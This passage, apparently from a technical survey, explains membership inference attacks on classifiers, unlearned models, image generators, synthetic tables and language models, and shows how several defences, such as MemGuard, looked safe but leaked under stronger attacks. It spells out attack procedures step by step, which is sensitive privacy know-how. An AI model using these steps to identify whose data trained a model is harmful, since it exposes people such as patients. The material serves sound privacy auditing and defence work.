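Knolle and colleagues' patient scores also average over datasets, since each of their models trained on a different random half of the patients. A hospital that released one model could therefore expose somewhat different people from those with the highest scores. This difference may be small for Knolle and colleagues' larger datasets. Guépin and colleagues suspect that a record's unusualness varies less between large samples, and they found the lowest miss rate on CIFAR-10, their largest dataset.

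Since a record's risk depends on the other records in the training set, deleting the most exposed ones does not make the rest safe. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 and scored each of its 50,000 training images across 200,000 models. At an FPR of 0.01%, the attack caught 1.5% of members. Among the 45,000 least exposed images, it caught only 0.1%, which implies that it caught about 14% of the other 5,000. The researchers then deleted those 5,000 images and trained new models on the rest. The TPR on the remaining images rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, because some that had been relatively safe became more exposed after the deletion.

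The researchers tested several other explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, because two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. To test whether deleting hard images had freed capacity for the model to memorise others, they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100, but the remaining images stayed just as exposed. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates.

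The protection seems to come from a few similar images. For ten of the newly exposed images, deleting all 5,000 raised the average membership advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only 25 images, chosen separately for each of the ten, produced more than half of that increase. For ten images that had been almost perfectly safe, deleting 25 chosen images raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14.

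A record-level audit applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. If some patients withdraw their data and the hospital retrains its model, others who had looked safe may become exposed. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to have deleted so that a particular person becomes easier to identify.

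## Have defences and unlearning methods that passed the test held up?

Many have not held up. Several defences that cut attack accuracy to about 50% still leaked membership information when other researchers tried a different attack. Some unlearning methods had looked nearly as private as retraining but did much worse once the attacker judged each record separately. Training with differential privacy has held up best so far.

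### Two defences that reached 50%

Nasr and colleagues proposed adversarial regularization, a defence that trains a classifier and an attack model against each other. Nasr and colleagues' own attack scored within two percentage points of chance on the defended classifiers.

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the probabilities it returns. The defender first trains their own attack classifier. For each query, they look for a small change to the probabilities that brings this attack classifier's output to 0.5, equivalent to a random guess, without altering the predicted class. They then apply the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a fixed budget. Jia and colleagues expected the same noise to mislead other people's attack classifiers too. The best of their six attacks reached 50.1% accuracy on location check-ins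 and 50.3% on Texas hospital stays.

Song and Mittal tested both defences again with simpler attacks, such as per-class confidence thresholds, instead of a neural network.

| Defence and data | Best attack without the defence | Accuracy reported for the defence | Best simple attack | "Correct means member" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization, shopping | 67.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% | 58.1% |
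| Adversarial regularization, Texas | 67.8% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| MemGuard, locations | 81.1% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| MemGuard, Texas | 79.4% | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The last column shows the crude attack that relies only on whether the model classifies a record correctly. The Texas classifier behind MemGuard correctly classified 99.95% of training records and 51.77% of new ones, so this attack scores about 74% (50% plus half the gap). MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so it could not have lowered that figure. Those two accuracies were therefore enough to show that 50.3% underestimated the leak.

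Song and Mittal blame the original tests, in which four of the six attacks on MemGuard took no account of the defence. The other two allowed for some noise, but not for the way MemGuard generates it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, would train shadow models with the same defence and use those models to choose thresholds.

Adversarial regularization reduced leakage, but stopping training earlier reduced it about as much. On the shopping data, the defended classifier labelled 76.6% of new records correctly, and the best attack on it was 59.5% accurate. An undefended classifier saved partway through training labelled 76.4% correctly, and the best attack on it was 59.2% accurate.

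### Hiding the signal or removing it

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues call MemGuard's approach confidence masking, because the model still treats members differently but its confidence scores no longer show it. They recovered the difference from predicted classes alone by measuring how much they could alter a record before its predicted class changed, since members usually withstand larger changes.

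The simplest version of their attack adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the model still gives the correct class. A more precise version starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the record in small steps, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. The remaining distance is an estimate of how far the record lies from that boundary, and it can be used in place of the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per image were enough to match an attack with access to the full list of probabilities. The researchers estimated the cost at about $0.25 per image.

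MemGuard cut the accuracy of a confidence-based attack on the shopping data from 86.1% to 50.0%, but the random-noise attack scored 87.4% with or without it. On Texas hospital stays, the confidence-based attack fell from 84.0% to 50.0%, while the random-noise attack stayed at 80.3%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got these results even though they let MemGuard change the probabilities by any amount. They also tuned adversarial regularization until a confidence-based attack was within three percentage points of chance, and label-only attacks again did significantly better. They suggest checking for masking by comparing a confidence-based attack with the crude attack that counts every correctly classified record as a member. If the confidence-based attack does much worse, the defence is probably hiding the signal.

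Removing the signal means training a model that depends less on any one record. Of the methods Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, only DP-SGD and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced leakage, including for unusual records. Both made the classifier less accurate. For DP-SGD to match the accuracy of an undefended model, epsilon had to exceed 100, a value that guarantees almost no privacy. Accuracy fell much less when training started from a model already trained on other, non-private images.

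Better generalisation alone was not enough to prevent membership inference. Training on shifted copies of each photograph raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 49.7% to as much as 58.7%, but it also made the model easier to attack with shifted copies, because the model had learned those too.

Researchers still propose defences that add noise to a model's outputs. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), for example, adapts the noise to each query. Label-only attacks should still work against such defences unless the noise also changes many predicted classes. *TIER* (2026) reports that MemGuard and similar defences are ineffective against attacks that use attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer.

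### Five newer defences and their most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five defences that offer no formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident. It then replaces the probabilities in each answer with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from staying below a chosen level, by reversing the direction of training whenever it drops too far.
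- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model learns to copy their answers, but for each record it copies only models that did not train on that record.
- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one model on the private data and a second to copy the first model's answers on synthetic images.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) learns general image features without labels, then trains a simple classifier on those features. The researchers tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. SSL is not designed to protect privacy, but they included it to show how a standard attack can miss a leak.

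They compared these with DP-SGD, tuned to be about as accurate as the other defences. Every method had to classify at least 88% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. For each method, they trained 64 models on the same 49,500 images plus a random half of 500 others. They then guessed which of the 500 each model had trained on, using the other 63 models as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allowed 16 false positives.

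The standard evaluation ran LiRA on a random sample of 500 images. The stricter one replaced the sample with canaries designed to resemble the most exposed records, and the researchers adapted the attack to the defence where they could. An earlier experiment with 20,000 undefended models shows why the choice of images matters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Images with deliberately wrong labels were about as exposed as that one, and testing them took only 64 models.

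The table gives the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Accuracy on new images | Standard evaluation | Most exposed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
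| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) appeared to be the safest of the five defences in the standard evaluation, but it was the second worst, after RelaxLoss, at protecting the most exposed records. DFKD's second model never trains on real images, but it still learned enough about the wrong labels to reveal that they were in the original training data.

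Which records are most exposed depends on the defence. Wrong labels made no difference to the attack on SSL, because SSL learns its features without labels, so the researchers used out-of-place pictures from ImageNet instead. They also attacked the part of the model that learns the features, which requires access to the model's internals. HAMP masks the model's confidence, so they used an attack that needs only the predicted labels.

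SELENA's developers had proved that its group of models leaks nothing about a record if the models are queried only on that record. But training the final model involves querying them on the other records too. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, some of the models queried on the duplicate will have trained on the mislabelled image, and their outputs may pass on its wrong label. The attack caught 13.8% of mislabelled images that had no duplicate and 52.7% of those paired with one. It could hardly do better than about half, because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. CIFAR-10 contains some near-duplicate pairs.

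DP-SGD did much better at similar accuracy, but it had almost no formal guarantee in these tests because epsilon was over 3,000 for the medium-accuracy version and over 100 million for the high-accuracy one. Its low scores are therefore evidence of privacy only if the attacks were strong, as was true of MemGuard's. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beat LiRA. The advantage also disappeared when they pushed accuracy to nearly 92%. They suggest a model may have to memorise some rare examples to be that accurate. The study covers only one dataset, and its canaries are deliberately extreme cases, so the right-hand column does not describe a typical person's risk.

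Later evidence also favours DP-SGD. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on an image generator trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. Without DP-SGD, the attacks identified between 10.2% and 22.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1, 4 or 10, none identified more than 1.8%, and every AUC was between 0.481 and 0.529. *DIME* calls this a "complete defense", which is too strong because these averages could hide a few exposed people.

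Testing practice has improved unevenly. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) proposes informal defences for outliers and noisy records, which standard evaluations miss, but leaves measuring TPR at low FPR to future work. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) presents a way to identify the most exposed records without training more models, which could reduce the computation needed for stricter tests.

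A single attack can also miss much of what a defence leaks. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly caught different members at the same false-positive rate. Even repeated runs of one attack, with only the random numbers changed, caught noticeably different groups. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, combining several attacks and runs caught five times as many members as the best single attack.

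### Why 50% is the wrong goal for unlearning

Developers who test unlearning on the forget set often count a score near 50% as success. This works only if the forget set and the held-out set are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither. They may differ if deletion requests don't come from a random sample of people.

Suppose a photographer withdraws 200 dark, blurry photographs from a training set. The table shows invented results for four models. The attack labels a photograph as a training member if the model classifies it correctly.

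| Model | Withdrawn photographs classified correctly | Held-out photographs classified correctly | Attack accuracy | Accuracy with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Partly unlearned | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained without them | 60% | 90% | 35% | 65% |
| Unlearned too far | 0% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The retrained model is the right standard because it has never seen the withdrawn photographs, and the attack on it scores 35%. The partly unlearned model reaches exactly 50% only because it still retains enough information about the photographs to classify 90% of them correctly. If the goal were 50%, even the original model would look better than the retrained one.

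The last row shows how a score below chance can expose deleted records. The model gets all 200 deleted photographs wrong, so an attacker who looks for mistakes instead of correct answers will find every one of them, while wrongly flagging only 10% of the held-out photographs. This could be worse than ordinary membership inference because deleted records are often more sensitive than the rest, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024).

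A tester should therefore compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Matching average scores are not enough, because an unlearning method could remove too little of some records' influence and too much of others', and these errors could cancel out in the average. A stricter test takes one record at a time and compares models that unlearned it with models that never trained on it. The record is equally difficult in both cases, so 50% attack accuracy is the right target again.

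### Per-record attacks on unlearned models

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* applies this stricter test to inexact methods, which adjust an existing model without a formal guarantee that the records are gone. Its attack, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA's per-record calibration. Half of the shadow models train on the record and then unlearn it, and the other half never train on it.

The researchers trained 256 CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Each forget set had 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the usual forget-set attack were right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best methods, SCRUB and one that shrinks many of the model's weights towards zero, the usual attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's accuracy was two to three times as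 far above 50%, even though the usual attack had the advantage of learning from the target model's labelled outputs. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the usual attack, which needs less compute, may still be useful for comparing methods.

Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for it. For both of the best methods, more than half of the remaining training images became easier to identify. Nearly 70% did for another method, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the remaining data. Many unlearning methods train further on the remaining data, which can make the model overfit to it.

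The same study shows how hard it is to know when to stop unlearning. The researchers planted random strings in the training data of Google's PaLM 2 language model and then tried to make the model unlearn them. U-LiRA was least accurate after two passes through the strings. By the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model's losses on the strings had become abnormally high. The researchers then tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning a string once its loss reached the level expected of a string the model had never seen. Unlearning the remaining strings still pushed many of those losses higher, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

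Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even this underestimates the leak, because the forget sets were chosen at random and contained mostly safe records. Their test, RULI, targets vulnerable records. It separately measures whether an attacker can tell unlearned records from records the model never saw, and whether the model behaves on each record as a retrained model would. The attacker sees only the final model. Against a method that unlearns by raising the loss on the forget set, RULI identified at least 20% of the unlearned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images at a false-positive rate of 1%. For seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text, it identified up to 54%. Naderloui and colleagues also found that most inexact methods did not closely match retraining.

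These stricter tests are not yet standard. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, from 2026, still applies one logistic regression to every record.

### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

Even retraining from scratch can expose a deleted record if the attacker also saw the earlier model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, designed an attack for someone who has saved the original model's answers and can query the new one:

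1. The attacker trains a shadow model, then retrains it many times, leaving out a different record each time.
2. For each left-out record, the attacker saves the probabilities from the shadow model before and after the deletion, and labels the pair "deleted". Pairs for records that neither version trained on get the label "never used".
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart, using either both lists of probabilities or the difference between them.
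4. The attacker gives this classifier the target's old and new answers for the record in question.

The attack works because removing a record tends to change the model's answer on that record more than its answers elsewhere. Against a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, while the before-and-after attack reached 0.89, so the deletion itself exposed the record. Neither a forget-set test nor a comparison with a retrained model would detect this leak, because both examine only the final model. The attack also worked when the developer deleted several records at once.

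Chen and colleagues tried four countermeasures. Showing only the highest probabilities did not stop the attack, even when the model returned just one. Differential privacy, smoothing the probabilities, and returning only the predicted class all worked. But *Machine Unlearning* reports that Lu and colleagues bypassed that last defence in 2022 by altering the record slightly and checking where the two models' predictions differed.

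Records that stay in the training data after unlearning are at risk too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), an attacker with access to both the original and unlearned models identified these records as members much better than LiRA and other existing attacks did.

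## How are image generators and synthetic data tested?

A generative model returns new samples instead of a label with a confidence, so a tester needs another signal to distinguish members from non-members. Researchers have mainly used three: the score from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, the distance from a record to the nearest generated sample, and the model's error when removing noise from the record. The choice depends on the kind of generator and how much of it the attacker can access.

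### The discriminator's score

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator tries to tell those samples from the training data. If the GAN overfits, the discriminator may learn to recognise individual training images and score them higher than other real images.

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first membership inference attacks on generative models. The attacker knows how many images in a pool of candidates were in the training set, scores every candidate with a GAN's discriminator, and labels that many of the highest-scoring images as members. Against a GAN trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, every "member" guess was eventually correct.

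Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, so an outsider may have only generated images. The attacker can train a new GAN on those images and use its discriminator. In the same CIFAR-10 test, about 2,220 of this attacker's 6,000 "member" guesses (37%) were correct. Blind guessing would score 10%, because 10% of the candidates were members. The other 3,780 guesses were wrong, so the FPR was about 7% and the balanced accuracy about 65%.

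Hayes and colleagues also tried a cruder attack on the same kind of GAN, using each candidate's average distance from the generated images, but it did no better than guessing.

### Distance to the nearest generated sample

Averaging over all the generated images hides the few that closely resemble a training record. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses only the generated sample closest to the record in question. The attacker collects about as many generated samples as there were training records and answers "member" if the distance to the closest one is small. For photographs, the distance combines differences between pixels with differences in the features that an image-recognition network detects.

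An attacker who can choose the generator's input can search for the input whose output best matches the record. An attacker who also has the generator's weights can search faster and more accurately. In tests on face photographs, the attack's AUC was at least 0.03 higher with the weights than with only generated samples.

Simple images are easy for any generator to approximate, just as some photographs are easy for any classifier. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a second GAN on similar but separate data. They measure how far an image is from each GAN's nearest sample, then subtract the second GAN's distance from the target's. Suppose these distances are 0.20 for the target and 0.21 for the second GAN for a plain portrait, and 0.50 and 0.80 for an unusual one. The differences are −0.01 and −0.30, so the unusual portrait is much more likely to be a member, even though its raw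 distance from the target's nearest sample is larger.

The samples-only attack became much weaker as the training set grew. With up to 512 face photographs in the training set, it had an AUC above 0.95 against two of the GANs. Two other GAN-based models seemed nearly safe, with AUCs only slightly above 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that distance was a worse guide to membership for these models because they produced poor images. Subtracting the second GAN's distance raised the AUC on one of them, VAEGAN, by as much as 0.2, so its low score had partly reflected a weak attack.

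### A diffusion model's denoising error

Attacks designed for GANs do not transfer well to diffusion models, as *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Diffusion models, which include the image generator Stable Diffusion, learn by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the model tries to predict that noise. Its error is the training loss, so an attacker can use it much as Yeom and colleagues used a classifier's loss:

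1. The attacker chooses a noise level t and draws random noise ε of the same size as the image.
2. The attacker mixes the image x₀ with the noise: x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones. If it is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise.
3. The attacker gives the model the mixture, the noise level and any caption, and the model predicts the noise.
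4. The attacker calculates the squared difference between the predicted noise and ε.
5. The attacker repeats this with fresh noise and at other levels, averages the errors, and answers "member" if the average is below a threshold.

Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, so its x₀ is the compressed version of the image. The attacker needs direct access to the noise predictor, which an ordinary image-generation service does not offer.

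An early study, *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), tested models trained on faces and medical images. Its attack used the model's error at low noise levels and identified up to 100% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, though larger training sets made the attack harder. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA's record-by-record comparison to diffusion models. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that diffusion models memorise more readily than GANs.

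### What happened when researchers matched the images

Many early tests used small models that had trained on each image hundreds of times. Tests on large public models often took members and non-members from different collections. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) repeated three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had trained for about one pass over some 600 million images from LAION, a web collection. They took non-members first from MS-COCO, a different collection of photographs, and then from LAION itself.

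All three attacks start from the denoising error. SecMI measures how well the model reconstructs an image partway through denoising. PIA replaces the random noise with noise the model predicts, and PFAMI compares the error on an image with the error on altered copies.

| Attack | AUC, MS-COCO non-members | TPR at 1% FPR, MS-COCO | AUC, LAION non-members | TPR at 1% FPR, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
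| SecMI | 0.699 | 28.9% | 0.523 | 1.3% |
| PIA | 0.762 | 31.2% | 0.535 | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 0.587 | 21.2% | 0.510 | 1.6% |

Both tests used the same model, so most of the earlier success came from the choice of non-members. An image classifier with no access to Stable Diffusion could separate LAION from MS-COCO, correctly labelling 90% of the members and mislabelling 12% of the non-members.

Liang and You conclude that current attacks are unreliable as evidence in copyright cases, but their results are less reassuring about privacy. One attack trains a classifier on the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. It labelled 70% of LAION members and 27% of LAION non-members as members, a balanced accuracy of about 72%. The classifier without access to the model reached only 53% on the same images. A false-positive rate of 27% is far too high for a lawsuit, but the gap in accuracy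 suggests that the weights reveal something about membership. On another model, trained on comic images, the gradient attack did hardly better than the classifier without access.

### Newer attacks on image generators

By late 2026, attacks on Stable Diffusion's original training data had improved only slightly, but attacks on fine-tuned versions had become very strong. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on both. Their own attack, LoFIT, tests whether a different caption would improve the model's noise prediction. If an image was in the training data, training has already fitted the prediction to the image and its original caption, so there should be less room for improvement.

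The attacker makes two predictions from the same noisy image, one with the original caption and one with another caption. Let r be the first prediction minus the true noise, and δ the second prediction minus the first. LoFIT calculates

v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖,

where r · δ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. A negative v means that a small step towards the second prediction would reduce the error. The attacker averages v over many captions and noise levels, and treats a higher average as evidence of membership.

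The table includes two other attacks that use captions. CLiD measures how much the original caption reduces the denoising error. SD-MIA, from *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026), changes the wording of the caption and checks whether the generated images still resemble the original. It needs only generated images. The fine-tuned model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, further trained on 10,000 captioned photographs, and the pretrained model is version 1.5, with matched LAION images.

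| Attack | Fine-tuned: AUC | Fine-tuned: TPR at 1% FPR | Pretrained: AUC | Pretrained: TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | 0.524 | 1.3% | 0.527 | 7.2% |
| SecMI | 0.551 | 1.7% | 0.512 | 6.3% |
| SD-MIA | 0.519 | 1.3% | 0.571 | 11.2% |
| CLiD, with a threshold | 0.718 | 6.3% | 0.557 | 7.5% |
| LoFIT | 0.935 | 45.4% | 0.602 | 10.1% |

On the fine-tuned model, which had trained on each photograph about 32 times, a test using only the denoising error scored close to chance, while LoFIT identified nearly half of the members with few false alarms. When Cha and colleagues doubled the length of training, LoFIT's AUC rose to 0.994, but the denoising error remained a weak signal. LoFIT needs the original caption. With machine-written captions, its AUC on a model fine-tuned on the same photographs was only 0.641.

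LoFIT's lead on the pretrained model is less certain. The AUC of 0.602 in the table was measured with seven alternative captions per image. With 36, it was 0.573, almost the same as SD-MIA's.

Weak evidence about single images can add up across a set. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) argued that regulators should test whole sets of records to find out whether a developer used a particular dataset. In its developers' own tests, SD-MIA had an AUC of about 0.66 on single images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and above 0.95 on sets of 30. The AUC of 0.571 in the table would rise to about 0.84 for sets of 30 if the scores were normally distributed and each image gave independent evidence. An artist with many pictures online could therefore learn more about whether their work was used than a single-image test suggests. Any leftover difference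 between the member and non-member images would add up in the same way, so matching the two groups matters even more when testing sets.

### Why a distance check can pass leaky data

For synthetic tables, such as artificial patient or bank records, many developers check the distance to closest record (DCR) instead of running membership attacks. They measure how far each synthetic record is from its nearest training record, and do the same for held-out real records. In a common version, the synthetic data pass if the 5th percentile of their distances is at least as large as that of the held-out records. For example, if 5% of held-out patients are within a distance of 2 from a training record, no more than about 5% of synthetic patients may be that close.

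The DCR check catches a generator that copies many of its training records. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that the check can miss a leak that affects a few people, because it summarises the whole dataset. The paper adds that DCR can raise false alarms where real records cluster, because a synthetic record there would be close to a real one regardless of whose data was in the training set.

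Yao and colleagues compared DCR with an attack that uses shadow generators, the equivalent of shadow models for synthetic data. Stadler and colleagues had published the first systematic study of membership attacks on synthetic tables in 2022, and found that unusual records were especially vulnerable. The version that Yao and colleagues used tests one record at a time:

1. The attacker trains 1,000 generators on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record included.
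2. Each generator produces a synthetic dataset.
3. For many random combinations of columns, the attacker counts how many synthetic records match the record in question.
4. The attacker trains a classifier on these counts to tell whether a generator's training data included the record, then applies it to the published dataset.

To score the attack, the researchers trained more generators, using Guépin and colleagues' fixed-dataset method.

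They tested three generators on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed DCR and two similar checks, yet in most combinations the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for many of the unusual records they tested. To see whether only unusual records were at risk, they tested all 1,000 training records for one generator, Baynet, on US census data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic dataset had passed. Each AUC was estimated from about 1,000 generators, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a value as high as 0.6.

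The most exposed record in the main tests shows how the distance check (DCR) fails. Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When that person's record was in the training data, CTGAN, a GAN for tables, produced at least one synthetic record with that value 92% of the time. When the record was left out, it never did. An attacker who looked only for that value would have a balanced accuracy of 96%. But DCR weighs all 15 columns equally, and the synthetic records with that value were not the closest ones to the real person's record.

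### Density ratios and the MIDST competition

An attacker can avoid training shadow generators by comparing densities. In DOMIAS, which van Breugel and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker looks for places where synthetic records are more common than expected from real data. The attacker estimates the density of synthetic records around the target record and divides it by the density of real records there, estimated from a separate reference dataset.

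Suppose 12 of 10,000 synthetic patients closely resemble a woman with a rare combination of illnesses, compared with 3 of 10,000 patients in the reference data. The ratio of 4 suggests that the generator learned from her record. For a patient with common conditions, the counts might be 300 and 290, a ratio of 1.03. That patient has far more close neighbours, but they are little evidence of membership. The comparison works only if the reference data come from the same population as the training data, since a rare illness could be more common in the hospital that trained the generator.

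Yao and colleagues found that DCR also missed leaks from diffusion models for tables. They used the winning attack from MIDST, a 2025 competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, ran on synthetic bank data. In *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026), the organisers report more than 700 entries from 71 participants. They scored each entry by its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, so blind guessing would score 10%. One team won all four tracks:

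| What the attacker had | Single table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and synthetic data | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

With equal numbers of members and non-members, a score of 25% means about 71% of the attacker's "member" guesses were right. When attackers had access to the generator for linked tables, the winning attack reached 35%, but no other entry did significantly better than guessing.

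*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that attacks designed for image generators failed on tables. The choice of random noise had a large effect, so the winners trained a classifier on the model's errors across many noise samples and levels. The organisers offered two single-table generators, TabDDPM and TabSyn, but counted only each team's better result. Most teams attacked TabDDPM, so the competition did not establish whether TabSyn is safer or just less studied.

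### Classifiers that also model the data

Some classifiers, like generators, learn what the data look like. A generative text classifier learns P(X, Y), the joint probability of a text X and a label Y, whereas a discriminative one learns P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the text. To classify a review, the generative classifier calculates the probability of that exact text occurring with each label, positive or negative, and picks the label with the higher probability.

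These joint scores can reveal membership even when the final label probabilities do not. Suppose a model gives one review log-likelihoods of −100 as positive and −102 as negative, and gives another −140 and −142. Converting the scores to label probabilities keeps only the difference between them, which is 2 in both cases, so each review gets an 88% probability of being positive. The original scores also show that the model gives the first review a much higher likelihood overall, perhaps because it was trained on that review.

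Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, attacked several kinds of classifier on nine text datasets. Using only label probabilities and the correct label, their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.62 against discriminative classifiers, 0.76 against diffusion-based generative classifiers, and 0.81 against generative classifiers that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. The results varied widely between datasets.

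The output mattered as much as the type of model. The researchers also trained models to read the text first and predict the label at the end. The attack had an AUC of 0.55 when these models gave only the label's probability, and 0.95 when they scored the whole text once with each possible label.

### When the tester has only the published samples

A chance-level score on published samples applies only to those samples. Someone who has the generator can produce more samples and also inspect how it works. If a hospital tests a synthetic dataset and finds no leak, that result doesn't show that it can safely release the generator later. In MIDST's single-table tracks, the winning score was 25% without access to the generator and 46% with it.

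The result also depends on how many samples the developer publishes. Suppose a generator produces a particular value once in every 20,000 records if a certain person was in its training data, and never otherwise. A release of 1,000 records would include the value about 5% of the time, so an attacker looking for it would have a balanced accuracy of about 52%. With 100,000 records, the value would almost certainly appear, and the attacker would be right more than 99% of the time. A developer who publishes more samples from the same generator therefore needs to test all the releases together.

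If the developer publishes one fixed dataset and keeps the generator private, a samples-only test matches what an attacker will see. The developer can still use the generator's code to train shadow generators and measure the risk to individual records. An outside tester with only the published file would have to guess how the developer made it, and could not score the attack without knowing whose records were in the training data.

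## Why do attacks on large language models score near chance?

Developers usually train a large language model on each text only about once, among billions of others, so a single text changes the model very little. The attacks most researchers have the resources to run also fail to detect much of that change. Some attacks seemed to work well until researchers noticed that the members and non-members differed in date, topic or formatting.

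### Cheap attacks on text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each token in a passage a probability based on the tokens before it. The passage's loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so an attacker who can see them can apply a loss threshold to text, as with photographs. The attack also has the same weakness, because predictable text can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. A standard copyright notice, for example, has a low loss in almost any model.

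*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss threshold with four attacks that try to correct for this. A lower score is stronger evidence of membership.

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss | The passage's loss |
| Compressed length | The loss divided by the passage's size after compression |
| Neighbouring texts | The loss minus the average loss on slightly altered copies |
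| Lowest-probability tokens (Min-K%) | The average loss on the least likely k% of tokens |
| One reference model | The loss minus another language model's loss on the passage |

Suppose two passages both have a loss of 2, but a compression program shrinks one to 100 bytes and the other to 200. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.02 and 0.01. The second passage contains more information, so the same loss is stronger evidence that it was in the training data.

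Min-K% scores a passage using only its least likely tokens, such as a rare surname. Suppose a passage has ten tokens, one of them a surname, and training on the passage lowers the surname's loss from 9 to 4 but leaves the loss of every other token at 1. The average loss falls only from 1.8 to 1.3, but the loss on the least likely tenth of the tokens, which is the surname alone, falls by 5.

LiRA would be a stronger test, but it needs dozens of shadow models, and few research groups can afford even one run of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large language model. An attacker can instead use an existing model as a reference, but that model should have trained on similar texts and few of the same ones. Duan and colleagues had trouble finding such a model because developers all collect much of the same web text.

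### Barely above guessing

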